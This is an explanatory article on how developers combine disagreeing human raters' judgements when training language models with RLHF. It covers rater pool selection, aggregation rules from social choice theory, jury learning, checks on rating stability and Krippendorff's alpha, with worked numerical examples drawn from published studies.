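# Finding Consensus Among Raters After Feedback Is Collected: Methods, Assumptions and Evidence

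## What it means to find consensus after feedback is collected

Companies that build language models ask people, called raters (or annotators, labellers or crowdworkers), to judge what the models write, and they use the judgements in further training. Raters often disagree about which of two replies is kinder, funnier or less harmful, but the company has one model to train and must do something with the disagreement. Post-hoc consensus is agreement that someone constructs from differing judgements after collecting them. The simplest method is a majority vote. A more elaborate method, which a developer can also use, is to produce a new text that everyone in a divided group is prepared to endorse.

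Finding consensus is hard because it involves two groups of people. The rater pool is the people who gave the judgements, usually a small group of paid workers. The target population is everyone whose preferences the result should reflect, such as a product's users or a country's inhabitants. A developer observes agreement in the pool but wants to draw conclusions about the population.

### How judgements train a model

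A language model is first trained to predict text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a large model at this stage that was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to continue. It produced the right name, then fragments of text about internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. To make such a model answer questions, developers fine-tune it, which means training it further, in this case toward outputs that people judged to be good.

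The best-known way to fine-tune on human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, lays it out in four steps:

1. Raters rank several outputs by some criterion, such as which is less harmful.
2. If more than one rater judged the same output, the developer merges their judgements with an aggregation rule, meaning any rule that turns several people's judgements into one result.
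3. The developer fits a reward model to the rankings. This is a second model that predicts a score for any output, including outputs no rater ever saw.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that it produces higher-scoring outputs more often.

Raters can give each output a mark, say from 1 to 5, or they can compare outputs with each other. Lambert reports that training on comparisons is the common practice. In a pairwise comparison, the rater judges which of two outputs is better, so the winning output may still be wrong. Anthropic's early raters used an eight-point scale to mark how strongly they preferred one reply, but the developers kept only which reply won when they fitted the reward model.

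The usual formula for the fit is the Bradley–Terry model. If the reward model gives outputs A and B the scores r_A and r_B, then

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)).

If the scores are equal, A should win half the time. If A leads by one point, it should win about 73% of the time, and if it leads by two points, about 88%. Fitting means adjusting the scores to make the recorded judgements as probable as possible.

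*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) remains the standard reference for this recipe, which OpenAI used to make InstructGPT. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The reward model's training data covered about 33,000 prompts. During reinforcement learning, a penalty kept the language model from drifting too far from its starting point.

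Some newer methods skip the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), for example, adjusts the language model directly from the pairs of better and worse outputs. Coyne points out that the question of what the judgements mean stays much the same, because DPO uses the same human preferences. RLHF has also become a smaller part of post-training. Lambert describes it as one component, alongside training on example answers and reinforcement learning on problems where a program can check the result. Developers now get some of their preference data from other AI models, and nobody outside the companies knows how much for the latest systems.

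### Why one model cannot follow every rater

Feedback is subjective when two careful raters can disagree without either having made a mistake. For a long time it was hard to tell how often this happens, because developers tended to publish only the merged labels. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual ratings behind two sets of comparisons, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which three to five people judged each pair. Excluding pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference, raters disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2.

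The researchers then read samples of the disagreements to find out why they occurred. Length was the most frequent cause, present in 38% of the disagreements in one set and 44% in the other. For example, when a prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one model reply was 356 words long and the other was 53, and people differ on which they want. Vague prompts were another cause. For the prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one reply described the server as robust and scalable, while the other printed a command prompt. Outright errors in the responses played a part in 14% of disagreements in the first set and 24% in the second. These shares rest on the researchers' own reading, and when three of them sorted the same examples independently, their agreement was moderate (about 0.6 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The broad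 finding that most disagreements come from differences in what people like still seems reasonably safe.

Raters can disagree even when they are experts. For *GrowLoop* (2026), a method of evaluating conversational replies, a fixed panel of domain experts rated every response and was unanimous on only about half. The experts disagreed about tone, length, what the user was feeling, and whether a reply should offer advice.

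*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works, traces disagreement to the text, the task and the rater, and separates random variation from systematic variation. Averaging over more raters reduces random variation, because if one rater misreads a sentence, four others will outvote the mistake. It doesn't remove systematic variation. If a third of people prefer short answers, hiring four hundred more raters only gives a more precise estimate of that share.

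But a reward model assigns each output a single number. Suppose three of four raters prefer A to B. After a majority vote, the training data record only that A won, and training widens the gap between the two scores as far as it can. If the developer keeps all four votes, the ideal fit gives A a 75% chance of being preferred, which corresponds to a lead of about 1.1 points. This reflects the split more accurately, but the same lead could come from four people who each lean mildly towards A, or from three who like it and one who finds it offensive. In either case, fine-tuning tilts the model towards A for every user.

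In practice, even the narrower score gap expected for disputed pairs may not appear. Zhang and colleagues trained some reward models on majority labels and others on all the individual labels, then tested them on 500 unseen pairs from each set. For both kinds of model, the score gaps for disputed pairs were similar to those for pairs on which the raters agreed.

InstructGPT's data contained even less information about disagreement. Raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time, but to save money, only one contractor judged most comparisons, so the data seldom showed who would have disagreed. Fitting the reward model combined the contractors' judgments. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that one model is unlikely to suit all contractors when they disagree, and that the average preference may be the wrong target when a text mostly affects a minority.

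Some of the conflict among raters arises because a comparison question makes them pick a winner even when they would accept both replies. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, instead asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three responses as acceptable or not, with three people rating each prompt. On 79% of the 107 prompts, a majority accepted at least two responses, so any rule that picks one winner would discard a response that most of the raters accepted. But participants said yes to 65% of everything they saw. If each judgment were an independent draw with a 65% chance of yes, regardless of content, about 80% of prompts would still have two or more majority-approved responses. The 79% figure therefore mainly shows that people are permissive when they can accept more than one response. The claim that the discarded responses reflect coherent local points of view has to rest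 on the reasons participants wrote down.

### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase "post-hoc consensus" appears in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (2023), a review of 95 papers on training language models with human feedback. On the difficulty of turning an idea of a "good" output into a measurable signal, Kirk, Bean and colleagues recommend that researchers model the noise and spread of the feedback or establish such a consensus, rather than "ignoring disagreement by aggregating responses". Their example is *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), in which Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues trained a model to write statements that small groups with differing political opinions would endorse.

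The distinction Kirk and colleagues draw between consensus and aggregation is hard to maintain. When three of four raters choose A and the training file records "A", the file shows an agreement that did not exist among the raters. Dropping disputed items has the same effect. HelpSteer2 left high-disagreement samples out of its public release, and the remaining data looked like the work of people who mostly agreed. Both procedures create consensus after collection, as writing a joint statement does, and the term post-hoc consensus properly covers all three.

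The distinction is still real. Bakker and colleagues showed the finished statements to the people who had given the opinions and asked whether they agreed. In an ordinary labelling project, outvoted raters never see the result, and nobody finds out whether they could accept it.

### Other ways to handle disagreement

A developer can try to prevent disagreement by giving raters strict guidelines, but Kirk and colleagues found that several projects with very prescriptive instructions still got low agreement. To the extent that such instructions work, they replace the raters' opinions with those of whoever wrote the instructions.

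Researchers can also keep disagreement in the data as a distribution. For instance, a soft label can record that 60% of raters chose one option and 40% the other, and a model can learn to predict those shares. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that keeping the distribution is a different goal from finding one broadly acceptable response, because a reply that offends nobody may leave out what many people think.

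Personalisation fits the model to each user or group, so that people who like short answers get them. Wu and Bodhwani note that predicting one person's preferences well does not show that a system represents the disagreements of a population. Even with personalisation, a company that wants a single policy on something like dangerous requests has to choose one.

### What people agree on, and what their agreement shows

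Raters may agree on a label, a statement or a principle. The date of Malaysia's independence, an example from Chua and colleagues, can illustrate all three. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia, which also included Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore, was formed in 1963. If raters must label one of two answers as better, they will split, and a vote will discard one of the dates. A statement could give both dates and explain what happened in each year, which might satisfy everyone. A principle would go further and cover all such cases, perhaps by requiring a model to name both events whenever the answer depends on which territory the user means.

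When raters agree on a label, they settle one case, while a principle also applies to cases they haven't seen. But raters can more easily agree on a principle without meaning the same thing by it. Kirk and colleagues observe that few people oppose "helpful, honest and harmless" because the words are abstract and people interpret them differently. Two raters may both accept "avoid harm" and then disagree about whether a particular joke is harmful.

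Coyne's analysis is the most useful guide to what agreement among raters shows. Sometimes raters only apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to assess. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged this, writing that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". Agreement among such raters shows that they understood their instructions.

A developer may go further and treat agreement as evidence that an answer is correct. The classical support for this is Condorcet's jury theorem. If each of three raters is right 70% of the time and they err independently, their majority is right about 78% of the time, and adding more raters improves this further. The theorem applies only to questions that have a correct answer, such as whether a reply contains a false date. Whether a reply is charming has no correct answer unless the question becomes how many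 people in some population would find it charming, and then high agreement is no longer a sign of quality. If the population is split 60 to 40 on such questions, two people picked at random agree only 52% of the time, so a pool of raters that agreed 90% of the time would be a poor sample.

Agreement may instead mean a fair compromise, a result that people accept although many would have chosen something else. Whether it is fair depends on how it treats the people who would have chosen differently. Coyne mentions the familiar defence of majority rule, that someone outvoted today may win tomorrow. This defence applies badly to a rater with settled minority tastes, who loses the same comparison repeatedly.

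In its strongest sense, consensus is a mandate, meaning that the model should behave a certain way because the raters decided it should. Coyne argues that raters have this authority only if they are a random or representative group, like a small legislature, and the developer agrees to be bound by their decisions. Choosing raters because they agree with the designers, or overruling them when they don't, destroys the independence that gives them authority. A company that does this and still presents the outcome as the public's choice shifts responsibility for the model's harms onto people who never controlled the model.

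## Deciding whose agreement counts

A developer chooses its raters before it combines any ratings, and that choice can determine the result. Suppose people fall into two groups with different tastes. Members of group A rate three responses, X, Y and Z, at 7, 5 and 1 on a seven-point scale. Members of group B rate them at 1, 4 and 7. The developer averages the ratings and trains the model toward the response with the highest average.

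| Who gives the ratings | Mean for X | Mean for Y | Mean for Z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four people from A, one from B | 5.8 | 4.8 | 2.2 | X |
| Equal numbers from A and B | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 | Y |

In the five-person pool, X's mean is (4 × 7 + 1) / 5 = 5.8. In a population with equal numbers from both groups, it is (7 + 1) / 2 = 4.0, and Y wins with 4.5. The winner changes even though nobody has changed their opinion and the developer used the same rule both times. If A's share of the raters is p, the means are 1 + 6p for X, 4 + p for Y and 7 − 6p for Z. So X wins when A makes up more than 60% of the raters, Z wins when A makes up less than about 43%, and Y wins in between.

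The result also depends on how raters are asked. Suppose there are two groups of equal size. Group A prefers response X to Y and Y to Z, while group B prefers the reverse. In pairwise comparisons, every pair ties, and the data don't show that neither group hates Y. If people vote for their favourite, Y gets no votes. Y wins only if the developer collects ratings and assumes that a 5 from one person means the same as a 5 from another.

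A developer who knows the true mix can correct the means by giving the one B rater four times the weight of each A rater. This restores the means of 4.0, 4.5 and 4.0, but one person's ratings then represent half the population. The developer also has to decide which population the weights should match.

### The groups with a claim

Ouyang and colleagues listed the people whose preferences had shaped OpenAI's InstructGPT. The researchers wrote the instructions, the contractors judged the outputs, and OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts. In some cases, what the customers' end users valued also influenced the model. They separately named members of the wider public as a group to consider, since the model might affect them directly or indirectly.

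The developer's claim to decide is strongest on matters of style. Coyne argues that a company has a property interest and a reputational stake in how its product talks, so it needn't consult the public about whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral. Leaving decisions with the developer also makes clear who is responsible when the model does harm. But the ownership argument weakens as more of the consequences fall on people outside the company.

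Hired raters are practical because they are available and can learn a complicated task. Ouyang and colleagues kept their team of raters small so that they could communicate closely with people doing the work full time. These advantages make hired raters useful stand-ins for other people, but don't give them any special right to decide how a model behaves.

Users know what they wanted from a reply, and its consequences affect them. But the customer who pays for a model may be a business whose interests differ from those of the model's users. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a customer who wants people to spend as long as possible on its platform. OpenAI's early customers were also skewed toward its employees' networks, because for most of the project the company selected customers from a waitlist that began with those employees.

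People who never use a model can still have a stake in it, for example when an employer uses one to summarise their job applications. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, would ideally take into account the preferences of everyone an AI system will affect. They suggest that small children and animals, who can't answer questions, may need people appointed to represent them.

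Citizens have a claim to be counted even if they don't use the model and it has no traceable effect on them. Coyne's example is whether a model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. Who won is a matter of fact, but a refusal by a widely used product raises a question of democratic legitimacy, and Coyne thinks the public should have binding input on that question. A company that sells one model in many countries would still have to decide which public to ask.

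A developer can let different groups decide different questions. Coyne recommends collecting judgements on each quality separately, so that the company might decide on tone, the community on offensiveness, and people with medical knowledge on drug dosages. The developer must eventually combine these judgements, and somebody has to decide how much weight each one gets. Coyne leaves this problem open, but points out that a single reward score already contains such a weighting.

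### How the raters' role changes the rule

Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters: carrying out the designers' judgement, supplying evidence, and holding authority. Each role calls for different raters and a different way of combining their feedback.

If raters are meant to apply the designers' judgement, the developer should choose people who answer as the designers would, and test them against the designers' own answers. Disagreement then counts as error, and a majority vote is a sensible way to remove it. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), a single rater agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the most common answer among three raters did so 77% of the time. In the example of X, Y and Z, if the designers share group A's tastes, then X is the right answer and a good rule discards the answer from the rater in B.

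Raters who supply evidence about a fact should know the subject, and Condorcet's reasoning again makes a majority vote defensible. When the evidence is about what a community likes, the raters should resemble that community. Coyne argues that the developer should then keep the percentages, because it set out to measure how opinion is divided. If half the people love X and dislike Z while the other half feel the opposite, that split is the accurate finding. The means of 4.0, 4.5 and 4.0 make this population look mildly indifferent.

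If the raters hold authority, the developer should draw them at random or make them representative, and the choice of rule becomes a question of fairness. Majority rule is the usual starting point, but Coyne says a developer may have reason to give a minority group more weight, and that settling on a rule takes further moral argument. One argument for Y in this case is that nobody rates it below 4. A rule that ranks responses by their lowest rating, which is one kind of welfare function, would choose Y in both rows of the table.

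Raters infer their role from the wording of the question. Coyne contrasts asking "Which best fits company policy?" with asking whether most people would find an output offensive, or whether the system should be able to produce it at all. A rater who enjoys a crude joke might answer that policy forbids it, that most people would find it offensive, and that the model should be able to tell it. When the instructions leave the role unclear, an aggregation rule may combine answers to three different questions.

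InstructGPT's instructions had this problem. The researchers asked for outputs that were helpful, truthful and harmless, without saying by whose standard, and told raters to settle borderline cases by considering which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant. That question calls for a personal preference, although the researchers had selected raters partly for agreeing with them. Raters also had to put helpfulness first when producing the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Consistent ratings in either phase would therefore partly reflect the priorities raters had been given. Coyne suggests that unclear roles may help explain why raters so often disagree, but cites no experiment that tests this.

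### Who the raters have been

Early studies used small pools of raters. In most of the papers that Kirk and colleagues reviewed in 2023, fewer than 100 people guided or evaluated the model. Only nine of the 50 papers on training large language models documented their raters well, for example with a demographic breakdown. Kirk and colleagues also report that 20 people gave 80% of the feedback in one study and that five people gave half of it in another.

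*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that roughly 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80% of Anthropic's data when the researchers were deciding which workers to keep. The researchers also hired people through a second platform, so the share in the finished dataset may differ. In *WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI trained a model to answer questions by searching the web. Five of its 56 contractors provided around half the data. If those five made half of the 21,548 comparisons, they averaged more than 2,000 each. One contractor's preference for long answers could then account for about a tenth of what the reward model learned about length.

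Screening narrows a pool further. For InstructGPT, candidates flagged text that might provoke strong negative feelings, ranked model responses, and wrote replies to sensitive prompts. Ouyang and colleagues compared the flags and rankings with their own and graded the replies. They then chose among the candidates subjectively, using soft cutoffs of 75% agreement and a score of six out of seven for the replies. Because they couldn't hire by demographic criteria for legal reasons, they also asked candidates for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech. The same restriction would hinder a developer who wanted a representative pool.

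A test like this screens out careless candidates, but it also screens out careful ones whose tastes differ from the researchers'. If the researchers belonged to group A, a candidate from group B would disagree with them on every pair of X, Y and Z and fail. The remaining raters would be unanimous, with means of 7, 5 and 1, and the developer could mistake the effect of its hiring for a consensus. The 75% cutoff also looks demanding, since *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time, although on a different task. Leaving out the raters who agreed less did not help in that project.

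*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, describes it as standard to screen raters by their agreement with other raters and with experts. For its 2022 project, Anthropic instead selected people for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and let them decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The researchers later found that they agreed with the raters only about 63% of the time, which they called poor. That is a fair description if the raters were supposed to reproduce the researchers' judgement. But if they were supposed to give independent opinions, the disagreement may mainly reflect differences of opinion or some careless rating, and there is no way to tell which from the percentage alone.

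Kirk and colleagues describe the raters in this literature as overwhelmingly US-based, English-speaking and aged 25 to 34. InstructGPT's raters only partly fit this description. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 17% were American, 22% Filipino and 22% Bangladeshi. About three-quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a degree. They are still an unrepresentative sample of chatbot users, though not because most were American.

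Having the same raters evaluate the finished model can't reveal any of this. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early paper on the method, calls that practice "perilous". A good score shows that the model has learned what these raters reward, but not whether they reward the right things.

### Naming the jury

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, tried to make the choice of raters explicit. Their system classifies online comments as toxic or acceptable, and the developer specifies whose views should decide. It needs a dataset that records who gave each rating and some information about each rater. Theirs had 107,620 comments, each rated from 0 to 4 for toxicity by five people from a pool of 17,280. When the researchers reduced these ratings to toxic or not toxic, raters disagreed with each other 35.9% of the time.

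The system reaches a decision in four steps:

1. The developer fills the seats on a jury, normally twelve, by describing who should sit in each one, such as a Black woman or a conservative man.
2. The program draws people from the dataset who match the descriptions.
3. A model predicts how each of them would rate the new comment, and the program averages the twelve predictions.
4. The program repeats this with other people who fit the same descriptions, for 100 juries in all, and takes the median result.

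The prediction step works like a film recommendation service, combining the text of the comment with what the model has learned about each rater and the rater's groups. Its predictions missed individual ratings by 0.61 points on average, against 0.90 for a standard classifier that makes one prediction for everybody. Among the racial groups reported, the standard classifier's error was largest for Black raters, at 1.12, and the model reduced it to 0.65. When the model's only information about raters was their groups, the error was 0.81, so most of the improvement came from information about the individual. A developer who fills seats by race, gender and politics alone therefore controls only part of what determines the verdict.

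Gordon and colleagues asked 18 online moderators to design juries for an imaginary platform, and could analyse the choices of 16. In the original dataset, 74% of the raters behind an average comment were White. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members, or about three-quarters of the seats. They also had 31.5 times as many non-binary members, a ratio this high because the dataset contained so few. Most of the moderators said they wanted diversity or fairness, and ten deliberately gave priority to the groups that the sample comments attacked rather than matching the population.

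On average, the new juries reversed 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions. Some of these reversals may be due to the new model rather than the people on the jury, because the comparison changed both, and a more accurate model would change some decisions even with the old mix of people. Running the new model with a jury that matched the dataset would have separated the two effects. The reversed comments were more divisive, though. Pairs of raters disagreed about them 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the rest.

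The jurors never see the new comment or discuss it with each other, and a wrong prediction assigns them a vote they would not have cast. The developer also can't choose jurors who aren't in the dataset, and the program blocks groups with too few members.

Coyne treats jury learning as an example of raters holding authority, because it raises the question of who should decide. But it doesn't seem to meet Coyne's own conditions, which are a random or representative group and a developer who agrees to be bound by its decision. The developer picks the jury and can pick again after seeing the verdict. The program also calculates the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a decision. Gordon and colleagues offer this to show how much the result depends on the jury's make-up, but a developer could also use it to find a jury that gives the answer they want. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge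 that a developer who selects racist jurors will get a racist model, and that platforms might use juries to avoid blame. They recommend publishing the make-up of any jury in use.

### Why the rule is also a choice of values

A perfectly chosen pool would still leave the aggregation rule open. Social choice theory, the study of how to turn individual preferences into a group decision, has many examples of this. Conitzer and colleagues give one in which 23 people rank three options, here called P, Q and R:

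- 4 people rank them P, Q, R.
- 4 people rank them P, R, Q.
- 9 people rank them Q, R, P.
- 4 people rank them R, P, Q.
- 2 people rank them R, Q, P.

The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. R wins with 25 points, ahead of Q with 24 and P with 20. Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first places, here R, and transfers its six votes to those voters' next choices. P then beats Q by 12 to 11. The third rule, ranked pairs, compares the options two at a time. Majorities prefer P to Q (12 to 11), Q to R (13 to 10) and R to P (15 to 8), which forms a cycle. The rule drops the narrowest majority, P's over Q, and Q comes first.

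Each option wins under one rule, and all the rules use the rankings correctly. The Borda count favors options that many people rank second, instant runoff gives more weight to first choices, and ranked pairs gives the most weight to larger majorities. The rankings can't determine what kind of support should count, so whoever chooses the rule has to decide.

No mathematical rule avoids this choice either. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule for combining rankings can meet four reasonable conditions at once. The rule must accept any set of individual rankings and return a consistent group ranking. If everyone prefers P to Q, the group must too. The group's choice between P and Q must depend only on how people rank those two. No single person may dictate the result. Conitzer and colleagues draw the usual conclusion that the third condition should be relaxed,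 so that preferences about other options have some influence. The theorem does not apply to ratings, because they contain more information than rankings, but a developer who averages ratings has to assume that different people's numbers are comparable.

Developers who never think about voting still use a rule to combine raters' judgements. Conitzer and colleagues point out that RLHF assumes there is one true reward function, which human judgements reflect with some noise. When raters want different things, fitting the reward model amounts to holding an election under rules nobody has examined. They expect a more principled approach to be fairer and more widely accepted, but their argument is theoretical and they do not test it on a trained model.

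### Whether agreement makes a result legitimate

Agreement among raters about how a model should behave does not by itself give the model public backing. A hand-picked committee can be unanimous without having any right to decide for others, and an election can bind everyone who voted against the winner even when the result is 51 to 49. Coyne does not include agreement among the conditions for authority, and advises against using it as a quality check when raters hold authority, because a representative group will usually contain people who disagree.

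One objection is that paid raters can never have authority over the company that hires them and writes their instructions. Coyne replies that organisations do create bodies that have power over them, as governments do with independent agencies. Such an arrangement is therefore possible, but a company would have to set it up and accept decisions it disliked. None of the rater pools described above worked that way.

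A more serious difficulty is that the people most affected may be missing. Even a fair sample can miss them if it is small. If a group makes up 5% of the population, a random draw of 20 people will include none of its members about 36% of the time. If one member is drawn, the other 19 people can outvote that person on every question. Coyne therefore distinguishes representation, which matches the population's proportions, from diversity, which ensures that people in different situations are present at all. Diversity matters more for learning what kinds of harm a model might do, because people outside a group often fail to anticipate what will hurt it. Conitzer and colleagues suggest borrowing the methods used to select citizens' assemblies, or letting affected people elect or delegate representatives.

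Developers reply that somebody has to decide. Gordon and colleagues argue that no classifier can please every user, and Ouyang and colleagues say the same of language models. Refusing to choose wouldn't help the people who are absent, because the model's original training data and the company's staff would then determine how it behaves. Separate models for separate groups would reduce some of the conflict, but Ouyang and colleagues note that these could still affect people outside the group that chose them.

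This reply answers the demand that every affected person take part first. It does little to justify a particular pool, because a developer with only five raters could say the same thing. A developer who relies on it should still explain why these people and this rule were the best available, and give others a way to dispute that explanation. Gordon and colleagues suggest modelling this on American courts, where a party can object if a juror is removed on improper grounds. They also hold that the organisation that deploys the classifier remains accountable for its decisions, whoever sits on the jury.

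## Checking that ratings are stable enough to combine

Even if a developer chooses its raters fairly and its rule for combining ratings carefully, the result can be meaningless, because the ratings may not reflect anyone's preferences. In PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for language models' replies, one person scored the same exchange on three occasions. A user wrote "Hello", the model answered "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and the person scored the reply 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. The average is about 53, but nothing suggests that the person had a middling opinion of the greeting.

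In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) use such cases to argue that developers should check whether ratings are preferences before deciding how to combine them. Combining ratings assumes that each rater has a preference, that the task captures it, and that the combined answer is useful when raters differ. Research on disagreement has mostly questioned the last assumption, but adding more raters won't help if the first two fail.

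The concern that ratings may be unstable comes from survey research. The political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that on several political issues, people's answers bore little relation to their own earlier answers. They seemed to answer just because someone had asked. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters often have stable preferences, especially when one reply is clearly better, but expect preferences to be less stable on questions about harm, political neutrality or emotional support.

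### Four kinds of rating

Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four categories and recommend a different treatment for each.

| Category | Main test | What to do with the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no preference | Show the same item again later | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference: the rater forms a view while answering | Reword the item without changing its meaning | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
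| Measurement artefact: confusion or inattention produced the rating | Change the order, and include items with an obvious answer | Repair the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | Check that answers hold across time and wording and fit related answers | Train on it, keeping real differences between raters |

The scores for "Hello" are their main example of a non-attitude. Their example of a constructed preference is a rater who scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54. The reply can seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the rater has in mind that day. Such ratings still carry some information. If a person prefers A to B on 75% of occasions, a developer can reasonably treat that as a weak preference and train on it.

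In one artefact, a rater scored a reply that simply repeated the user's message at 47 on one occasion and 1 on another. Genuine preferences can also vary. Someone scored a reply that agreed with a political statement about insurrection at 63 and 85, and the researchers interpreted this as a real view that hadn't settled.

Repeating an item can show that a rating is unstable, but someone still has to judge why. A large change between repeats counts as a non-attitude if the content is a greeting and as a constructed preference if the content is controversial. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that non-attitudes and constructed preferences can produce identical numbers.

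These tests don't detect when raters consistently interpret a criterion in different ways. For example, one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both have stable preferences, but they are answering different questions. To detect this, a developer can interview raters about how they understood the criterion, or look for items that people from different groups answer differently even though their other answers are similar.

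### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

To see how common the problem is, Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets for pairs of prompts with similar meanings that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100, roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in a rater's scores.

In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent. An appendix puts the figure at 55% of 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold, and PRISM doesn't reconcile the two. The 136 pairs also include cases where different scores make sense. Only 65 had the same prompt and the same reply, and in only 44 of those did both replies come from the same model. These 44 pairs, with scores 15 to 90 points apart, are the clearest evidence of inconsistency. But the researchers selected them for being inconsistent and don't report how many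 identical pairs received similar scores, so they can't show how often raters contradict themselves.

The researchers classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine preference. They classified all 18 generic exchanges, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes. This only weakly supports the categories, because they used content type as one of the criteria for classifying each case.

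In the other dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were. One hundred people rated seven pairs of similar prompts, and the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 36% of the 673 observations. But four of the pairs contained real differences, such as a request for more graphic detail, and a careful rater should score those prompts differently. On the three pairs that a researcher judged to be equivalent, the two scores differed by more than 30 points in 17% of 281 observations.

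Two of these equivalent pairs show when averaging helps. One contained two requests for ways to find weaknesses in an app. Although 22% of raters changed their score by more than 30 points, the mean only moved from 48 to 49 because the increases and decreases cancelled out. The other contained two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. Here 24% of raters changed their score by that much, including one who went from 100 to 0, and the mean fell from 80 to 65. Adding more raters would not remove a shift that most of them share. The raters may also have seen a difference between the requests that the researcher had missed.

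Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistency changes the merged result. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy. For each rater and theme, they calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected for a random set of that rater's prompts.

A ratio near 1 means the theme made no difference to how much the scores varied. The half of the raters with lower ratios rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. Across all raters, the correlation between the ratio and the mean harm rating was −0.65, so less consistent raters tended to be more permissive.

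The mean rating from the consistent half of the raters was 13.2 points higher than that from the inconsistent half. The paper's summary describes this gap as the shift from removing inconsistent raters, but if the halves are equal in size, removing them raises the overall mean by about 6.6 points. The summary also says that filtering flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. The appendix describes a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took the majority verdict, with 50 as the dividing line. Compared with draws from all raters, 17 prompts changed label when only consistent raters were drawn, and 11 when only inconsistent raters were. The paper doesn't give the total number of prompts or explain how the 18.6% was calculated. Small panels will also flip some close calls by chance, so the useful comparison would be with removing half the raters at random.

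A more basic problem with the ratio is that it compares a person's scores for different prompts. Suppose a theme contains two mild requests and three dangerous ones. A rater who scores them 10, 15, 90, 95 and 95 has a much higher variance than one who scores them all above 90, but may just be better at telling mild requests from dangerous ones. Dividing by the rater's usual variance reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The problem might also explain why "inconsistent" raters look permissive, since they are the ones giving mild prompts low scores. The direction of the bias is therefore worth testing again with repeated ratings of the same prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues also say that nobody knows whether this kind of filtering improves a reward model.

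### Why agreement between raters is not enough

Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because the same person rarely rates an output twice in more widely used datasets. According to Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, teams often judge quality by how much raters agree with each other instead.

The simplest figure is the percentage of items on which two raters gave the same label. As James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, explains, this can overstate reliability when one label dominates, because raters who mostly choose "harmless" will often match by chance. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

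α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the disagreement observed and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

Suppose two raters label ten replies as harmless or harmful and disagree on two. They agree 80% of the time, so D_o is 0.2. Of their 20 labels, 16 are "harmless" and four are "harmful". If someone drew two of these labels at random, they would differ with probability

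D_e = (2 × 16 × 4) / (20 × 19) = 0.337.

Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.2 / 0.337, or about 0.41. The same 80% agreement can give very different values:

| Both say harmless | Both say harmful | Raters split | Raw agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 80% | 0.62 |
| 7 | 1 | 2 | 80% | 0.41 |
| 8 | 0 | 2 | 80% | −0.06 |

In the last row, the raters never agree that an item is harmful, which is the judgement a safety team needs most. Alpha also works with more than two raters, missing ratings, and numerical scales, for which the squared difference between two scores can measure disagreement. James recommends reporting a confidence interval with alpha, which matters a lot with only ten items.

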